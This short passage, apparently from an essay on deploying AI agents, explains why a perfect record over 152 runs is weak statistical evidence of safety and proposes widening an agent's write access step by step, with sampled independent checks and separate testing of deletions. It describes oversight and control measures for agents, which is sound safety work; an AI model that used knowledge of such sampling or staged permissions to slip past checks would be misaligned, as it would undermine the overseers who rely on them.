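Even a perfect record is limited evidence that an agent is safe. *Closed-Loop Autonomous Software Development via Jira-Integrated Backlog Orchestration* (2026) reports 152 runs in which an automated system never entered a state that it couldn't recover from. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 97.6% to 100%, so the failure rate could be as high as 2.4%. In the invented release example, a $15 review is worthwhile until the chance of harm falls below 0.05%. A company would need about 6,000 harmless releases in a row to be 95% confident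 that the chance was that low. Those releases would also have to resemble future ones, and a new model or new instructions would weaken the comparison.

A company can still widen access one kind of write at a time. If the agent has issued thousands of small credits and independent checks have found very few errors, the company could let it issue credits of up to $20 without approval and keep checking a sample. A good record on credits is no reason to let the agent delete old charges. The company could test deletions separately on a copy of the database and include some requests the agent should refuse.
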